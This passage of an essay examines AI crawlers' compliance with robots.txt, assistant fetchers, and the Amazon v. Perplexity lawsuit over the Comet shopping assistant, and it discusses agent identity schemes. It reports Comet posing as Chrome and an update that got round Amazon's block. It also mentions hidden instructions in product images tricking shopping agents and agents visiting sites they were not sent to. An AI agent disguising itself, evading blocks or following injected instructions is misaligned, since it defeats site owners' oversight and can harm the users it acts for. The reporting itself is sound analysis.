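| SEO crawlers, which help sites rank higher in searches | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Headless browsers, which run without a visible window | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Overall | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. An agent that weighs a norm against its own goals would behave this way, because a crawler that obeys a rule to wait still gets the pages it came for, only later, but it can't get them if it obeys a rule to stay out.

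However, many bots were already waiting 30 seconds before anyone asked them to. The request to wait made no statistically significant difference for Amazon's and Anthropic's crawlers, but the ban made a very large one. The 61.8% therefore overstates how many bots were following the rule, because it includes bots that were already slow.

The figure for the ban may instead understate compliance, because Kim and colleagues left out bots that made fewer than five requests under any version of the file. A bot that obeyed by reading the ban once and staying away for the remaining two weeks would have dropped out of the results.

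Operators' public promises to respect robots.txt were a good but imperfect guide to how their bots behaved. Kim and colleagues list 28 bots, 18 of them covered by such a promise. Under the ban, 11 of those 18 had compliance above 90%, including Amazonbot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and OpenAI's GPTBot. Another six of the 18, including Apple's Applebot, scored below 5%. None of the ten bots without a promise exceeded 38%.

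Compliance here was better than with the written rule in the two-firm market experiment. A large company has a reputation to protect, and a site that catches its crawler disobeying can block it by other means. The promises may not have caused the obedience, since companies that already intended to obey would have been more willing to promise.

### Violations that the logs can't show

A site identifies a bot mainly by its user agent, a line of text that the visiting program sends to identify itself. Kim and colleagues' logs from 36 websites contained 19,250 different user agents, of which only 405 belonged to known bots. The others could belong to people, or to bots that gave no recognisable name. A crawler that sends a browser's user agent can ignore every rule in the file without appearing in the compliance figures.

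The opposite error is also possible, because a bot can use a reputable bot's name. Kim and colleagues looked for bots that nearly always came from one network but occasionally appeared from others, and found 18 that impostors may have imitated. For example, 33 of the 9,103 visits recorded under Googlebot's name came from unexpected networks. These suspicious visits are too few to explain most violations, although the university's own filters may have removed other impostors before their visits were logged.

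The logs also don't record a bot's reasons. Some bots never requested the file during a test and still complied with it, perhaps by chance or because they had a stored copy. Others may have broken a rule only because they hadn't seen it yet. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently rechecked the file within a week, so a site that tightens its rules may have to wait some time before they read the new version.

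### Fetching a page for one user

An AI assistant often fetches a page because someone has just asked about it, whereas a crawler that builds a search index works through many sites on its own schedule. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) studied the assistants' fetches between September and November 2026. They put pages containing secret codes on their own two websites, asked AI services questions that required the codes, and checked which requests reached the sites. Each web address carried a tag for the service being asked, so they could identify a fetcher even if it gave a false name.

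Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, never requested it, and neither did anything Chen and colleagues could trace to xAI. The test sites allowed every crawler, so none of these fetchers broke a ban. But a fetcher that doesn't read robots.txt can follow its rules only by chance, unless it gets them another way.

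At Duke in 2025, ChatGPT-User had scored 100% under the ban, meaning it requested only the robots.txt file. OpenAI probably changed its policy between the two studies, though they used different sites. A site owner who relied on the 2025 result would have been wrong about the same program in 2026. In mid-October, while Chen and colleagues were still testing, Anthropic's fetcher stopped ignoring an instruction not to store copies of their pages.

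OpenAI argues in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each fetch. The dispute is about which agents the norm applies to. The standard is written for crawlers, which it calls automated clients, and doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers. Anthropic interprets its own obligations more broadly and makes no exception for these fetches.

Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reuse a page fetched for one user to answer other users' questions. This weakens OpenAI's argument, because the later users never caused a fetch and the site has no record that they saw its content. In this respect, the services are more like a search engine with a small index than a browser.

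The fetcher from xAI would be the hardest for a site to regulate. It presents itself as an ordinary browser, sends a median of six requests per question, and uses addresses on more than a thousand networks. In a check of 100 of its requests, only 38 came from companies that host servers. A site therefore can't name it in its rules or easily block its addresses. Chen and colleagues recognised it only because they had asked the questions themselves, which an ordinary site owner can't do.

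### What site owners have done

Many sites first responded by writing stricter rules. According to *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions on AI crawlers were almost unknown in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the text in the collections one study examined, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

Other measures don't depend on voluntary compliance by crawlers. Kim and colleagues mention puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, blocks on network addresses, and "tarpits" that feed crawlers endless fake pages. These move from a norm towards regimentation, but none makes violation impossible. AI can now solve many of the puzzles, which also annoy human visitors, and a blocked bot can switch addresses.

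A site can also charge for fetches instead of banning them, but Chen and colleagues note that a service may pay once and then use its stored copy for many answers. *terms.txt* argues that sites are using robots.txt as a licence when it can only express a preference, and proposes a file that sets out terms for consent and payment. The legal position is also unsettled. Kim and colleagues describe robots.txt as not legally binding, while *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites an argument that violations may have legal consequences.

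Excluding crawlers also hurts the site. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, believes that a small site has to choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. But being found may be worth less than it used to be. In a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when it didn't. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, but if they did, sites are losing some of the traffic that once led them to welcome crawlers.

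### An assistant in Amazon's store

In both file sharing and crawling, the society has trouble identifying who breaks its rules. Amazon knew whose software was in its store but still couldn't keep it out.

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. When a user asks for something on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser carries these out on the user's computer, in the user's Amazon account. Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves, but Comet identified itself as Google Chrome.

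In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written as Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025) gives the company's account of events. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing orders through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet assistant in its store and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the assistant. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got round the block.

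Amazon argues that it can't monitor or restrict agents it can't recognise. Kaba cites reports that attackers could take over Comet's assistant and steal customers' data. He also complains that the assistant shops badly, for instance by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

Perplexity replies that user agents are "agents of the user", according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, which also notes that Amazon had demonstrated its own shopping agent in April 2025. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that after Amazon sued in November, Perplexity called the case an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising.

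Amazon could be sincerely worried about security and also want to protect its advertising. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that sellers pay Amazon to show their products near the top of search results, and that an assistant can ignore those placements. It also defends Comet's practice of identifying itself as Chrome. Browsers such as Vivaldi and Brave often do the same, because some sites withhold features from browsers they don't recognise. This may explain why Comet first used Chrome's name, but not why an update got round Amazon's block.

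### What the courts decided

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On March 9, 2026, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. She relied on an earlier case in which a company kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect.

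The appeal depended on who was "accessing" Amazon's computers. Amazon's lawyer argued that the customer couldn't be acting alone, because the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity's servers. Educated Guesswork counters that Perplexity could in principle put a smaller model on the customer's computer. The assistant would then work without the connection, and Amazon would object just as much. But running the software locally wouldn't prove that the customer was in control either, because Perplexity could still use updates to change how the software behaves.

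The judges were unsure how to describe the situation. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, one judge suggested that the customer might be giving Perplexity a key to Amazon's computers, and another asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction, for reasons set out in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court found that the customer's browser, not Perplexity, communicates directly with Amazon's servers. It also rejected the idea that Perplexity uses the assistant as a tool to get in, finding that the customer does the accessing with the assistant's help. The assistant itself can't break the law because the law applies to persons, and the court held that the assistant is a tool. The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose customers to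 criminal charges.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the August ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The assistant can therefore keep shopping on Amazon as far as these two laws are concerned, and the lawsuit goes back to the district court.

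The ruling concerns only the meaning of "access" in the two anti-hacking laws. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, for example for causing Amazon harm that a civil court would recognise. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity may still face other legal problems. McCarthy also quotes a footnote in which the court says Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

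### One agent, four sets of demands

When Comet's assistant shops on Amazon, it serves its owner, the customer, and runs on instructions from its developer, Perplexity. Amazon has its own rules for the store, and the assistant also operates under American law.

These demands conflict. If the assistant identifies itself, it follows Amazon's rule, but Amazon can then block it from making the customer's purchase. Posing as Chrome lets it serve the customer but breaks the rule. The anti-hacking laws, as the Ninth Circuit reads them, don't resolve this conflict, because they neither require Perplexity to identify the assistant nor stop Amazon from blocking it.

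Perplexity, the developer, resolved the conflict. A customer who asks for a pack of batteries probably has no idea how the browser identifies itself to Amazon, and the model that picks the batteries doesn't choose this either. In the formal models the agent makes this decision, but here the developer made it once for every customer and could reverse it with an update. Amazon would see the same disguised browser whether the customer, the developer or the model had chosen the disguise.

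The ruling nevertheless attributes access to the customer, who may therefore be easier to hold responsible. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the blog's host, Eric Goldman, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Amazon would have good reasons not to. Educated Guesswork notes that a site that sues the developer doesn't have to pursue customers one by one. Amazon would also lose sales if it suspended those customers, like the marketplace that doesn't want to suspend its best buyers.

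A customer who leaves Amazon loses its range of products and any benefits tied to the account. Perplexity could remove Amazon from Comet, as Amazon has repeatedly asked it to, but a shopping assistant that can't use such a large store would be less attractive. This may be why Perplexity faced a lawsuit rather than withdraw, although its actions alone can't establish its motives.

The ruling also affects how developers will build agents. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents use. A developer can follow this advice without making its agent any more obedient, since the agent would do the same shopping from the customer's computer. The developer would be harder to sue under the anti-hacking laws, but the site would still bear any burden the agent imposed.

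### Holding an owner to account

A society can punish an owner only if it can connect the agent to that owner. Amazon knows which customer's account placed an order, but not always whether a person or an agent was using it. The operator of a website with a robots.txt file often doesn't know who a visitor is or whom it works for.

Chen and colleagues describe a system from Cloudflare, and related work at the IETF, in which an agent cryptographically signs its requests with a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce the same signature, so an impostor couldn't pass as Googlebot just by copying its name. Sites could then apply different rules to different agents and keep a record of each one's behaviour.

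But signatures identify only the agents that use them. Perplexity has little reason to sign Comet's requests if Amazon will use the signature to block them. A site could refuse all unsigned visitors, but that would also turn away people whose browsers don't sign requests. It would do better to offer signed agents a benefit such as faster access. Members of Friedman and Resnick's group similarly cooperate only with those who have a certified name.

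A signature also has to lead to someone who can pay a fine or answer a complaint. In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose a system of registries for this purpose. A company could register an agent under the name abc.com.atiagent.cn after proving that it controls abc.com. The registry would issue certificates and could record each registration in a public log, so that nobody could change it without being noticed. A central body would decide which registries to trust and could expel any that became malicious.

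How much this helps depends on what the registry checks. Zhang and colleagues accept other identifiers, including the fingerprint of a cryptographic key. Anyone can make a new key in seconds, so proof that an agent holds one doesn't reveal who owns the agent, and an owner with a bad record could register again. The proposal also allows a registry to review the organisation behind an agent, which would be slower but give an injured party someone to pursue.

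Even a reliable name wouldn't show who made a particular choice. A seller could trick a shopping agent into buying the wrong item by hiding instructions in a product picture, and the purchase would still carry the customer's name. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), researchers sent AI agents to websites they had built for testing. In extremely rare cases, an agent left for a website nobody had told it to visit. That site's owner could have learned from a certificate which researchers to contact, but the researchers hadn't asked for the visit.
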